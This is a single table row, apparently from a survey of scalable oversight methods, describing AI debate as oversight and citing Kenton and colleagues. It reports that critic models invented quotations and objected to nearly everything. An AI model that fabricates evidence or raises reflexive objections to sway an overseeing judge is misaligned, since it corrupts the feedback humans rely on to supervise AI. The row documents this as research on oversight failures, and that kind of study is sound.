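| Debate | An opponent with a reason to find faults | The particular complaint and any quotations | Critics invented quotations and objected to nearly everything (Kenton and colleagues) | A judge with a critic and a judge alone, with equal computation |
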